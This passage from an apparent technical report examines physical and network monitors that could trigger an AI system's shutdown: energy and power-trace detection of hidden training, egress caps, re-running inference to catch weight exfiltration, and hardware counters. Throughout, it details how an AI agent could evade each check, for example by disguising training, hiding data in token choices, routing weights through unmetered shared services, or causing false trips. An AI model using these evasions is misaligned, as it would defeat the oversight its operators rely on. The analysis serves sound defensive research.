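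Now add up the energy over the whole period. If the GPU does *N* declared operations and *H* hidden ones, at average costs of *r* and *q*, the total is

*E* = *rN* + *qH* + *E*₀

where *E*₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier measures only *E*. Honest work might have used expensive data at a time of high overhead, so a trigger that never trips on honest work has to tolerate that much energy. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the lowest and highest cost of a declared operation, and Δ*E*₀ the range of the overhead. A cheat hides the most by doing the declared work at *r*₁ with the lowest overhead and spending the energy saved on hidden operations. With *q* at its lowest possible value, this gives the energy budget:

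*H* ≤ [(*r*₂ − *r*₁)*N* + Δ*E*₀] / *q*

It is easier to compare machines if both sides are shares of *M*, the number of operations that the GPU could do in the period at full speed in the declared format. Writing *h* for *N*/*M*, the share of capacity that the declared work uses:

*H*/*M* ≤ *sh* + *b*, with *s* = (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*q* and *b* = Δ*E*₀/(*qM*)

More declared work gives more cover, so this limit rises with *h*. But the hidden work also needs time on the chip, and the declared work leaves at most a share 1 − *h* of the period free. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity limit is

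*H*/*M* ≤ γ(1 − *h*)

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound is the smaller of the two:

β = min{*sh* + *b*, γ(1 − *h*)}

One limit rises with *h* and the other falls. The worst case for the verifier is where they meet, at *h* = (γ − *b*)/(*s* + γ), and there

β = γ(*s* + *b*)/(*s* + γ)

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy costs on the A100 and took its peak speeds from NVIDIA's published figures. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

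| Quantity | A100 figure |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation, 16-bit numbers | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ |
| Lowest energy per hidden operation, 8-bit integers | 0.51 pJ |
| Range of the overhead | 41.2 W |
| Peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations a second |
| Peak speed in the hidden format | 624 trillion operations a second |

The slope *s* is (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51, or 2.14. The intercept *b* is 41.2/(0.51 × 312), or 0.26, with no conversion factor needed because a picojoule per operation times a trillion operations a second is one watt. With γ = 2, the two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, and β is 1.16.

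Over ten seconds in the same case, the GPU does about 1,310 trillion declared operations. Replacing the data that takes the most energy to process with the data that takes the least saves about 1,430 joules, and keeping the overhead low saves another 412. The saved energy is enough for about 3,610 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 pJ each, nearly three times the declared number.

A bound above 1 means the verifier can't rule out hidden work exceeding the GPU's full capacity in the declared format. The hidden work can exceed that capacity because it runs in a faster format. If it also had to use 16-bit numbers, the bound would be 0.66.

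### How the bound changes with more information

The calculation assumes the worst value for every quantity, but a real GPU may not be able to reach all of these extremes at once. To find out how much computation a cheat could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues constructed pairs of runs that declared the same work and drew almost the same energy, one honest and one with hidden computation. The largest hidden load that would have escaped the meter was 0.41 of declared capacity, compared with the 0.72 that the formula allows at the same level of declared work. For a verifier who has a meter and can check the declared format, the true worst case on this hardware is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

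The figure of 0.51 pJ favors the cheat because it is the energy used to multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. Blocks of a real language model, running on real text, use at least 2.53 pJ per operation. Substituting this figure into the formula, with everything else unchanged, reduces the bound to about 0.40. However, Kimpson and colleagues measured only two kinds of block, and some other useful computation may use less energy per operation.

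The verifier can do much better by re-running the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy that work should have used. Each row in this table adds one condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in the declared format | 1.16 |
| Re-running the work shows its energy cost, and the verifier can observe the clock speed | 0.34 |
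| Hidden work costs at least as much as the measured language-model blocks | 0.071 |
| The GPU was busy throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running alone therefore does not lower the verifier's bound to 0.059. The verifier also needs the clock speed, which affects the voltage and so the energy per operation. Without it, the bound stays near 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no independent way of observing the clock is ready for use. The second row also assumes that the verifier's hardware matches the operator's to within 0.05 pJ per operation. Energy per operation on several A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, but the researchers did not compare different kinds of chip.

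The forbidden run in the earlier example needs ten days at full capacity. A bound of 1.16 would not delay it, but a bound of 0.059 would stretch it to about 170 days. Inspectors with a 5% chance of finding the run each day would almost certainly find it in that time.

The bound in a real data centre is probably looser than these figures. For their experiments, the researchers read energy from the chip's own counter. A meter on the supply cable also measures cooling and power conversion losses, which make the overhead less certain. The researchers could not vary the clock speed, so the true range of energy per operation may be wider than the one they used. They also give no bound for many GPUs behind one meter, where a cheat can choose how to divide the work among the chips.

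### Recognising training from the supply current

An energy total does not show how power rises and falls during the period. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used that pattern to identify the kind of work a chip was doing. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200, a newer chip than the A100, and recorded five-second traces at ten million readings a second.

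The 930 genuine traces covered 17 language models and 25 other jobs, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. Each model did inference (running without learning) and three kinds of training. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always choosing the most common class.

Training is recognisable mainly because it repeatedly updates the model's weights, which inference does not do. During an update, the chip spends more of its time moving data than calculating, and the current drops briefly. Nearly all of the signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and the classifier was still about 95% accurate when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. A verifier could therefore use a much slower recorder.

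They then made 680 more traces, disguising training as inference in four ways. The table gives the detection rates as 95% intervals across the 17 models, and the loss of training speed for the four models for which they report it.

| Disguise | Caught by a detector that had no disguised examples | Caught by a detector trained on the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split weight updates | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
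| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Training diluted with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Low-rank training diluted with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Low-rank training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so each update is short and easy to miss. Adding a rule based on the drop in current raised detection of this disguise to 98–100%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so its success is little evidence that it would detect disguises nobody has tried yet.

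These losses directly measure how much an AI gives up by disguising its training. Training under a disguise takes between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long, and the detector still catches it in most cases. The delay matters a lot for a run that would take months, but it would matter much less to an AI that wanted to make a small change to an existing model, which might take a few hours even with the disguise.

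The classifier may not transfer well to new workloads. Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors on new recordings from an H200, taken at a much lower sampling rate and with a different model. The detector trained with disguised examples labelled every window of permitted prompt processing as training. The detector trained without them mislabelled 2.4% of those windows, but missed one run of hidden training entirely. Even a trigger that tripped on just 1% of harmless five-second windows would shut the system down about 170 times a day, since a day contains 17,280 of them.

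### Metering a whole data centre

A verifier may be unable to put a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter on a data centre's supply. When many GPUs train one model together, they alternate between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power, about once a second. This frequency drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so the paper uses an algorithm that tracks it. The algorithm detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows without a large training run.

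An inexpensive meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading every two seconds, the algorithm did no better than chance, so a billing meter that reports every few minutes would be no use.

Only one of the eight disguises in the simulation defeated the algorithm in more than a quarter of five-minute windows. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73% of windows without slowing the hardware. But it made learning less efficient, and in tests a small model needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. Over a full day, the verifier still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. Watching for longer doesn't guarantee detection, because the disguise worked much better at some rhythms than at others, so a run that escaped in one window was likely to escape in the next.

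Harmless activity can make power draw rise and fall in a rhythm like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of inference, servers that only process prompts, and the power management built into GPUs. A trigger based on rhythm alone could trip on any of these.

Equipment between the chips and the meter can also hide the rhythm of training. A large enough battery would flatten the load completely, and an operator might install one for a legitimate reason, since power swings strain the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the chips and the battery, or metering the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

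Software can smooth the load without a battery. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster that fills the dips in power with dummy calculations, and reports that this removed the pulses of training from the power trace. Kimpson and colleagues' tracking algorithm caught every simulated run that filled its dips, but they had no measurements from a real cluster to test it on. Dummy calculations use energy, so a verifier who checks total energy use as well as the rhythm of the power draw is more likely to notice them.

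### Why power reveals the kind of work better than the amount

Many low-energy operations can use exactly the same total energy as a few high-energy ones. To hide the amount of computation, someone only has to change how much energy each operation uses, and they lose nothing by reducing the energy used for the declared work. A power trace, however, contains thousands of readings whose timing comes from the structure of the job. Training needs weight updates, and training on many chips also needs regular exchanges of results. Hiding these means reorganising the job, which slows training or makes learning less efficient.

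Gargiulo and Kulp's probe does not respond to steady current, and their classifier ignores the overall strength of the signal. Their 97% result is therefore evidence only about the kind of work, not the amount. A trace that looks like training could come from a small experiment or from one chip's share of a very large run. To enforce a limit on the amount of training, a verifier would have to combine the pattern with an energy total, which has the wide margin described above.

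Some evidence suggests that training and inference also differ in their power use outside the laboratory. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite earlier measurements across a Microsoft cloud fleet that found systematically different power patterns for the two. Those measurements were made for energy planning, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that workloads would be difficult to classify from power against a determined state, though more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could record labelled examples. The later experiments are more encouraging, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested only four disguises, and an adversary who could practise against the detector might find a better one.

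### Harmful and harmless inference

Power is a poor trigger variable when the danger lies in what a model writes. Suppose an AI agent looks for a flaw in a hospital's software to break in, while another copy looks for the same flaw so that the hospital can fix it. Both process about the same amount of text, so they draw about the same power. As with the stolen password, the attacking agent needs no extra effort to avoid triggering a shutdown.

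Metering power can help if the machine shouldn't be running at all. For a GPU that is supposed to be idle, the bound on hidden work is just the intercept in the A100 calculation. That is 0.26 of capacity if the hidden operations use as little energy as possible, or about 0.05 if they use as much as the language-model blocks. An unauthorised copy of an AI system that used much more than that would raise the power above the level of a GPU that is really idle. The meter would show this without revealing what the copy was doing.

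Other side channels can carry information about the text a model generates. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a radio probe against the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. They used the emissions to identify, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 words about health and privacy the model had generated. For words without earlier recordings, their top 100 guesses from a vocabulary of about 128,000 included the correct word 67% of the time.

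The conditions were far easier than in a data centre. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's speed, recorded each of the 50 words about 2,400 times, and used a timing signal to line up the recordings. A GPU that serves many users mixes their requests, and a supply meter is much further from the circuits than a probe on the board. Even if the method worked in a data centre, it would let the verifier read users' private text, which most operators would refuse to allow. Heat changes too slowly to carry much information, so a temperature sensor could add a rough check on total energy but could hardly identify a short job.

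### An AI that controls only software

The experiments with disguises treat the operator as the adversary, and an operator can install a battery, rewire the supply or replace the chips. An AI that controls only software can't do any of these things directly, although it might be able to change the settings of a battery that is already there.

An AI that can write and start its own jobs can still choose what to compute, when, and with what data. Most of the disguises tested by Gargiulo and Kulp, and by Kimpson and colleagues, need nothing more, so the detection rates and losses of speed carry over fairly well to such an AI. It may be unable to change some settings, however. The platform where Kimpson and colleagues measured the A100s did not let them control the clock speed or the power limit, and an AI with an ordinary user's permissions would probably face the same restriction. An AI that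 obtained an administrator's password might be able to change both.

The larger difference is that the operator may now cooperate with the verifier. An honest operator can lock the clock speed, restrict the numeric formats, and provide samples of declared work to re-run. It can also keep a job list that the AI has no permission to edit. A verifier can't count on any of this from a hostile operator. With an honest operator, the conditions for a bound of 0.34 look achievable, and the lower figures depend on what the hidden work is.

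These advantages disappear if the AI schedules the jobs and writes the declarations itself. It could then declare work that never ran and use the energy for something else. The derivation assumes that the declared work took place, so somebody has to check that the work produced its results.

An AI hiding a long training run can easily change its activity to avoid the trigger if the verifier has only an energy total and a declaration. This becomes moderately hard to hard if the verifier also records the pattern of the current close to the chips, because the AI then loses speed and will probably be caught. In either case, an AI that can start jobs can easily cause false trips, but a protected list of jobs lets the operator look up which one caused the surge and block it without changing the trigger.

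## Measuring what leaves the network

An AI system that steals its own weights, leaks a password or attacks another company's computers has to send data out of the network where it runs. A trigger at the network boundary could measure the volume of this egress, meaning the number of bytes that leave in a given time, or it could check where the data goes or what it contains. Each measurement suits a different danger, and the AI would have to do different things to keep each one from triggering a shutdown.

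### Volume and the time a theft takes

The volume of data leaving a network limits how much can be stolen through it. If 10 gigabytes (GB) cross the boundary in a day, they include at most 10 GB of stolen data, however well the thief disguised it. This limit is much tighter than the one an energy total places on computation, because a byte never holds more than eight bits.

The guarantee sets a minimum time for a theft. If the weights take up *M* bytes, the thief can compress them by a factor *c*, and *u* bytes a day can leave unnoticed, the number of days is

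*T* = *M* / (*c* × *u*)

Suppose the weights take up 1,000 GB and 10 GB a day can leave unnoticed. Moving them takes 100 days, or 25 if the thief compresses them fourfold. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that weights can be compressed by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality.

Brown and colleagues assume the defender has a fixed chance *p* of discovering the theft each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The table uses this formula for the invented case, with a 5% chance of discovery each day.

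| Compression | Days needed | Chance of discovery before the theft is complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% |
| 4 times | 25 | 72% |
| 16 times | 6.25 | 27% |
| 100 times | 1 | 5% |

The hardest quantity to estimate is *u*. If a service sends out between 90 and 110 GB a day and the trigger trips above 110 GB, a thief who adds stolen data to the normal traffic can send up to 20 GB on the quietest day and nothing on the busiest. If the thief instead hides data inside the service's normal responses, the total doesn't rise, and *u* is the whole traffic multiplied by the share of it that can carry hidden data.

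The AI can also shift the reference by making its answers gradually longer, and it can cause a false trip with any large, pointless upload.

A designer can use the formula in reverse to choose a limit. For the theft of 1 TB to take at least 100 days when the thief can compress the data by a factor of 100, the limit on outgoing data must be no more than 100 megabytes (MB) a day.

### Limiting the rate in hardware

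A trigger reacts after the volume has crossed a line, whereas a bandwidth cap prevents data from leaving faster than a set rate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cap in a first draft of rules for protecting AI companies against the most capable state attackers. Any machine with direct access to the weights sits in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that itself has no connection to the outside world. Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can leave, and the limit holds even if an intruder controls the software inside undetected. Staff must carry any larger transfer out on encrypted physical media.

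The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately need to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption but leave for later the specific limits, which depend on the model's size and who might attack it. They suggest ways to keep legitimate traffic small, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. The cap may also make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, even for legitimate work. The draft treats a misaligned AI as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include measures designed specifically for misaligned AI.

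Anthropic adopted "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, when it raised its security standard for Claude Opus 4. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights, and when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the suspicious traffic. This resembles a shutdown trigger based on data volume, but it stops the traffic and leaves the model running. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone notices, which implies that they were not yet that low. Its announcement gives no figures. As a side benefit, the work forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

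The company designed that standard to protect against criminals, corporate spies and employees with limited access. The standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. An AI agent that helps run those systems has similar access, so it is unclear how well the controls would work against one.

A strict cap is hard to combine with a public service. Companies that serve models to customers often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres each day, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Compression can help the defender. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, asked a model to rewrite its answers more briefly and then compressed the result, which reduced the text to about 3% of its original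 size. At that rate, 300 GB of answers would shrink to 9 GB, still 90 times the 100 MB limit in the example above. Caps therefore suit research and training environments better than a popular chatbot.

### Destinations

A trigger can compare each outgoing connection with a list of permitted addresses and trip on anything else. This works best when the list is very short. On a network that should have no outside connections, as in the SL5 draft, a single successful connection is strong evidence that something is wrong. But an agent that does research on the web may have good reason to visit thousands of addresses, and many of those sites accept uploads.

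To keep this reading in the safe range, the AI needs a permitted destination that will pass its data on, which can be easy to find. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a package server, which supplies software to other machines. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who opens customer accounts and receives the weights through the model's answers. Customers have to be on the list of permitted destinations, so every destination looks normal.

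A list of destinations is more useful against an attack on a particular victim. An agent trying to break into a hospital's computers must send commands to them, directly or through another machine. If the operator has blocked every route except a few closely watched services, the agent must first compromise one of those services, which takes time and may expose the agent.

### Checking content by re-running the model

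Simple content filters look for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of digits. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief can get past these filters by encoding the data differently, and they propose a much stronger test that applies to text written by a language model.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the process and should get nearly the same text. If an intruder has taken over the server and is hiding stolen data in the choice of tokens, some tokens will differ from those in the repeated run.

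In the proposed design, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample, and the security team investigates large differences. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it did, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The sample has to be unpredictable, or a thief could hide data only in the answers that nobody will check.

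Honest repeats also differ slightly. Chips may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding errors sometimes tip the choice between two tokens. Rinberg and colleagues found this at about 2% of positions. A thief can hide data in these differences, but only a limited amount. If the check would accept any of *A* tokens at some position, the choice among them carries at most

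log₂ *A* bits

If the check accepts only one token at a position, that token can't carry hidden information. If it accepts two, the choice between them can carry one bit, and a free choice from a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens can carry about 17 bits. The sum of these limits over all positions is the most information an answer can hide, whatever method the thief uses.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, the check reduced this maximum to less than 0.5% of what unchecked text could carry. With 1 TB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. This calculation assumes the thief doesn't compress the weights. With 16-fold compression, the theft would take about 12 days, and with 100-fold compression, two.

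The false-alarm rate is harder to judge, because the paper reports it as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the main text. If the rate applies to each token, even 0.01% is a problem for an automatic trigger, because it would produce about seven false alarms in 250 answers of 280 tokens each.

### Collecting evidence over many answers

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, addressed this by combining weak evidence from many answers. Their monitor records whether each answer differs from its repeat by more than a given margin, with *A* = 1 if it does and *A* = 0 if it doesn't. Recordings of harmless traffic provide a cautious upper estimate, *q*, of how often this happens innocently. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

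1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where λ is zero or positive and depends only on earlier answers. In harmless traffic *A* averages no more than *q*, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. A theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that the chance of its ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The full version averages seven such calculations, each with a different margin.

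The researchers tested two kinds of attacker on four models. The stronger attacker knows the seed, unlike the weaker one, and can make its changes look more like rounding errors. The table shows how often the monitor caught each attacker within 250 answers. Harmless traffic never triggered the monitor.

| Model | Attacker without the seed | With the seed, slowest leak | With the seed, medium leak | With the seed, fastest leak |
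|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor typically caught the weaker attacker after 6 to 14 answers. It did badly against the stronger attacker on the last two models, whose honest repeats differ more often and so make the attacker harder to detect. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turned the 2025 method of Rinberg and colleagues into an alarm that sounds at the first token it rates as dangerous. That alarm went off on at least 98% of harmless streams and never caught the weaker attacker. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the results for individual tokens, so this tests one simple way to use their method.

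On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fastest undetected leak carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief would need about 260 trillion tokens to steal 1 TB of uncompressed weights, but only about 30 answers to steal a 256-bit encryption key.

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the operator records the reference while the server is known to be clean, and the mix of prompts, the hardware and the software stay the same afterwards. The harmless streams in the test were reshuffled samples of the same 250 answers, so they provide little evidence of how well the monitor would work if users began asking different things. Keeping the seed away from the server's main software would help by forcing an intruder into the weaker position.

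According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, the company has built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also digitally signs all its internal token traffic, which has caught one rare and harmless fault. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

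Re-running inference shows that the text came from the right model with the right settings, but not that the text is safe. If the model itself includes a password in its answer, the repeat will contain the same password and the check will pass. A shutdown trigger based on this check therefore protects against an intruder, or an AI agent, that has tampered with the software that serves the model, but not against a model whose ordinary output is dangerous.

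### A gateway that records all cluster traffic

Re-running requires a trustworthy record of what went in and out, and a verifier can't rely on the operator's own logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" through which all of a data centre's outside traffic would pass.

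The device computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data's contents. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the full data. Later, the verifier can pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work. If the operator has altered the data, its hash won't match the one the verifier received.

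Network traffic can carry hidden messages outside the data itself, for example in packet headers or in the timing of packets. The device overwrites the header fields that are free to vary with random numbers that the operator and the verifier generate together, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule. Each side can watch the other's components through optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre without letting the observer interfere, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

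The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues take the 2025 result to mean that about 0.1 bits per token can still escape. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to move 1 TB in under three days, or in about three and a half hours after 16-fold compression. This is a worst case in which the whole cluster is busy and the thief controls every answer. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and the researchers cite recent work that suggests this is practical. An operator could also send messages by faking hardware failures, but only about 1,000 bits a day.

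Nobody has yet built the device or tested it in hardware, though its designers expect a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months. The device does not restrict hidden messages sent into the data centre. It also works too slowly to stop an attack in progress, because a hash cannot be checked until someone re-runs the work behind it. A byte counter in the same place could trip immediately.

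### Dangers that take only a few bytes

The volume of outgoing data is highly relevant to detecting the theft of weights, because even after 100-fold compression, a 1 TB model is a 10 GB file, which stands out on a network that normally sends a few hundred megabytes a day. The AI can avoid tripping the trigger by sending the file slowly, but the theft then takes proportionally longer, which gives people more time to find it. If the limit is tight and the AI can't access the meter, the trigger is hard for the AI to manipulate.

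A password takes up perhaps 16 bytes, so an agent could send a stolen one inside a single ordinary web request with no extra effort, and no usable threshold on volume would catch it. Such a threshold would also miss a command that deletes a hospital's records or switches off a pump. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because legitimate work also involves sending requests of that size all the time.

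Useful knowledge can fit in a few bits, although the evidence on how few is mixed. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a weak model asked a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions and then revised its answers. On the easier tests, this fixed 23–72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved. But the weak model fixed 19–67% when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from reworking its answers rather than from the ten bits.

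The destination and content of outgoing data are more relevant to these small dangers, but usually easier for the AI to manipulate. An operator can search outgoing data for its own passwords, but the AI can defeat the search by encoding them. It is often better to make a leaked secret useless, for example by giving an agent credentials that expire after an hour and work only from inside the network. A volume trigger can then handle the theft of weights, which it detects well.

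### Where the tap must sit

The volume guarantee covers only data that passes through the meter, so all data leaving the network has to pass through it. Cankaya and colleagues make this an explicit condition of their design. They add that physical inspection would have to rule out other routes, such as radio signals or messages sent over the power line.

Shared services are the most likely gap. Suppose an operator meters the cable between its AI machines and the internet, but those machines also use a company-wide storage system with its own internet connection. An agent can write the weights to the storage system and send them out from there without passing the meter. Backup systems, software repositories and monitoring tools can create the same problem. The US standards agency NIST, in guidance that the SL5 draft reproduces, warns that telecommunications services shared between customers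 may bring extra risk even when contracts include security terms.

An operator can extend the boundary to include the shared service and meter the service's own connection to the outside. This closes the gap but mixes the AI's traffic with everyone else's, which raises the normal volume and makes it easier for a thief to hide stolen data. Alternatively, metering the link between the AI machines and the service keeps the readings separate. If that link carries a lot of legitimate data, the operator needs to give the AI its own small copy of the service or limit what the AI can write to the shared one.

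Encryption also affects where to put the meter. A meter outside the point where the data centre encrypts its traffic can count bytes and record addresses, but can't read the content. Cankaya and colleagues would place their gateway just inside that point, where the data is readable. If the AI's own machines also encrypt what they send, the operator has to store the keys so that a verifier can decrypt the data later.

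NIST's guidance tells organisations to test whether data can escape. To test a trigger based on outgoing data volume, the operator could send a large harmless file out through each shared service and check that the meter records each transfer. If a service delivers the file but the meter reading doesn't change, the AI could use that service to send out data without it being counted.

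## Reading hardware counters and logs

Hardware counters and logs can show much of what a power meter on the supply cable or a byte counter at the network boundary can't, such as which program a machine is running or which files an agent opened. But the readings reach the trigger through software that the AI or its operator may control, so either may be able to falsify them without changing what the AI does.

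### What the counters record

NVIDIA's management library, NVML, lets programs read a GPU's measurements of its own operation. These include utilisation (how much of the time the chip is busy), power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, and traffic on the bus that connects the chip to the rest of the computer. They don't include the model's weights or the text the model is processing.

Central processors have performance counters for much smaller events, such as completed instructions or failed attempts to find data in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. A processor can count hundreds of kinds of event, but only a few at a time. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) describes Intel processors with three fixed counters per core and four that software can assign. Only software with the operating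 system's privileges can assign them, though ordinary programs can read them.

Before a GPU reading reaches a shutdown trigger, it typically passes through the chip's firmware (its built-in software), an operating system driver, a software library and a monitoring program that sends it over the network. Anyone who controls one of these layers can change the reading.

### The dispute over detecting malware

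Security researchers tried using processor counters to detect malware long before anyone proposed using them to monitor AI. In *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters* (2013), Demme, Maycock and colleagues argued that malware must still carry out the same task however its author rewrites the code. A program that secretly records a phone's location has to start the GPS, wait for a signal and decode the data, and these steps should leave similar patterns in every version. Using 503 malicious programs and 210 others, they detected some mobile malware with nearly 90% accuracy and 3% false alarms. They also proposed running the detector in secure hardware beneath the operating system, where it would be hard for malware to switch off.

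*Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) disputes the claim in its title. The researchers objected that several earlier studies had tested classifiers on the same programs used to train them. They ran 1,924 programs, half of them malicious, and tested each classifier only on programs it had not been trained on. The best classifier averaged an F1 score of 81% over repeated tests. (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) More than 20% of alarms were false, and the researchers calculated that such a detector would flag 264 programs in a default installation of Windows 7. When they put ransomware inside the text editor Notepad++, every classifier missed it.

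Attackers use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. People also encrypt their own files for privacy, and the processor does the same kind of work in both cases. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the difference is who holds the key, and there is no reason to expect any counter to reflect that.

The measurements are also noisy. Two identical runs can give different counts, and a variation of 1–5% can be enough to spoil a detector, but Das and colleagues found that only 4 of 41 security papers using counters acknowledged the problem. A more recent detector still made many errors. In *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network on equal numbers of malicious and harmless samples, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 82%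 of the time with 16 counters and 77% with two. They also describe earlier work in which attackers worked out a detector's rules and then evaded it with little effort. Switching at random between several detectors helped, but an attacker who knew them all could in theory still evade them, though this became harder as the number of detectors grew.

Counters are more useful when the forbidden activity is an unusual kind of computation. For example, some researchers Das and colleagues surveyed recommend them for detecting cache attacks, which involve distinctive patterns of memory access. Training an AI model also has distinctive patterns, as the power traces showed.

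### Detecting AI training from nine readings

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether ordinary GPU telemetry could reveal training. They took nine NVML readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. The runs included training, inference and unrelated jobs such as video rendering. A detailed profiler would give finer counts, but Rahman and Tajdari cite a system whose profiler adds at least 1,200% to running time, far too much for constant monitoring.

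For each short window of readings, they calculated 166 features, such as average power and how regularly utilisation rose and fell. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to classify whether the chip was training. A simple threshold would not have been enough. In a separate test using a standard measure, the number of calculations per byte moved from memory, 101 of 286 harmless configurations fell within the range typical of training.

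The researchers then spent five rounds designing new disguises for training and retraining the classifier on the results, ending with twenty families of disguise. A classifier that had seen only undisguised work caught one of the early disguises 6% of the time and another not at all. The final classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. To estimate how well it would detect new ones, Rahman and Tajdari left each family out of the classifier's training data in turn and tested the classifier on it.

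| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All runs together, disguised and undisguised | 98.2% |
| Average over the 18 families designed without access to the classifier's internals, each left out of training | 95.2% |
| Average over all 20 families, each left out of training | 92.2% |
| Hardest family, left out of training | 42.6% |

Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as the average over the disguises, but the correct figure is 92.2%. The hardest family of disguises for the classifier was low-rank training, designed by an evader who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Rahman and Tajdari treat an evader having such knowledge as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. It is more plausible when the adversary is an AI agent with access to its operator's files, or when two governments that distrust each other insist on inspecting the classifier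 before accepting it.

Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were much easier to catch, at rates of 99.6% or more, because the chips have to exchange results. Large models need many chips, so this is encouraging for the most serious cases. However, the tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine and didn't cover custom low-level code or a service that answers many users at once.

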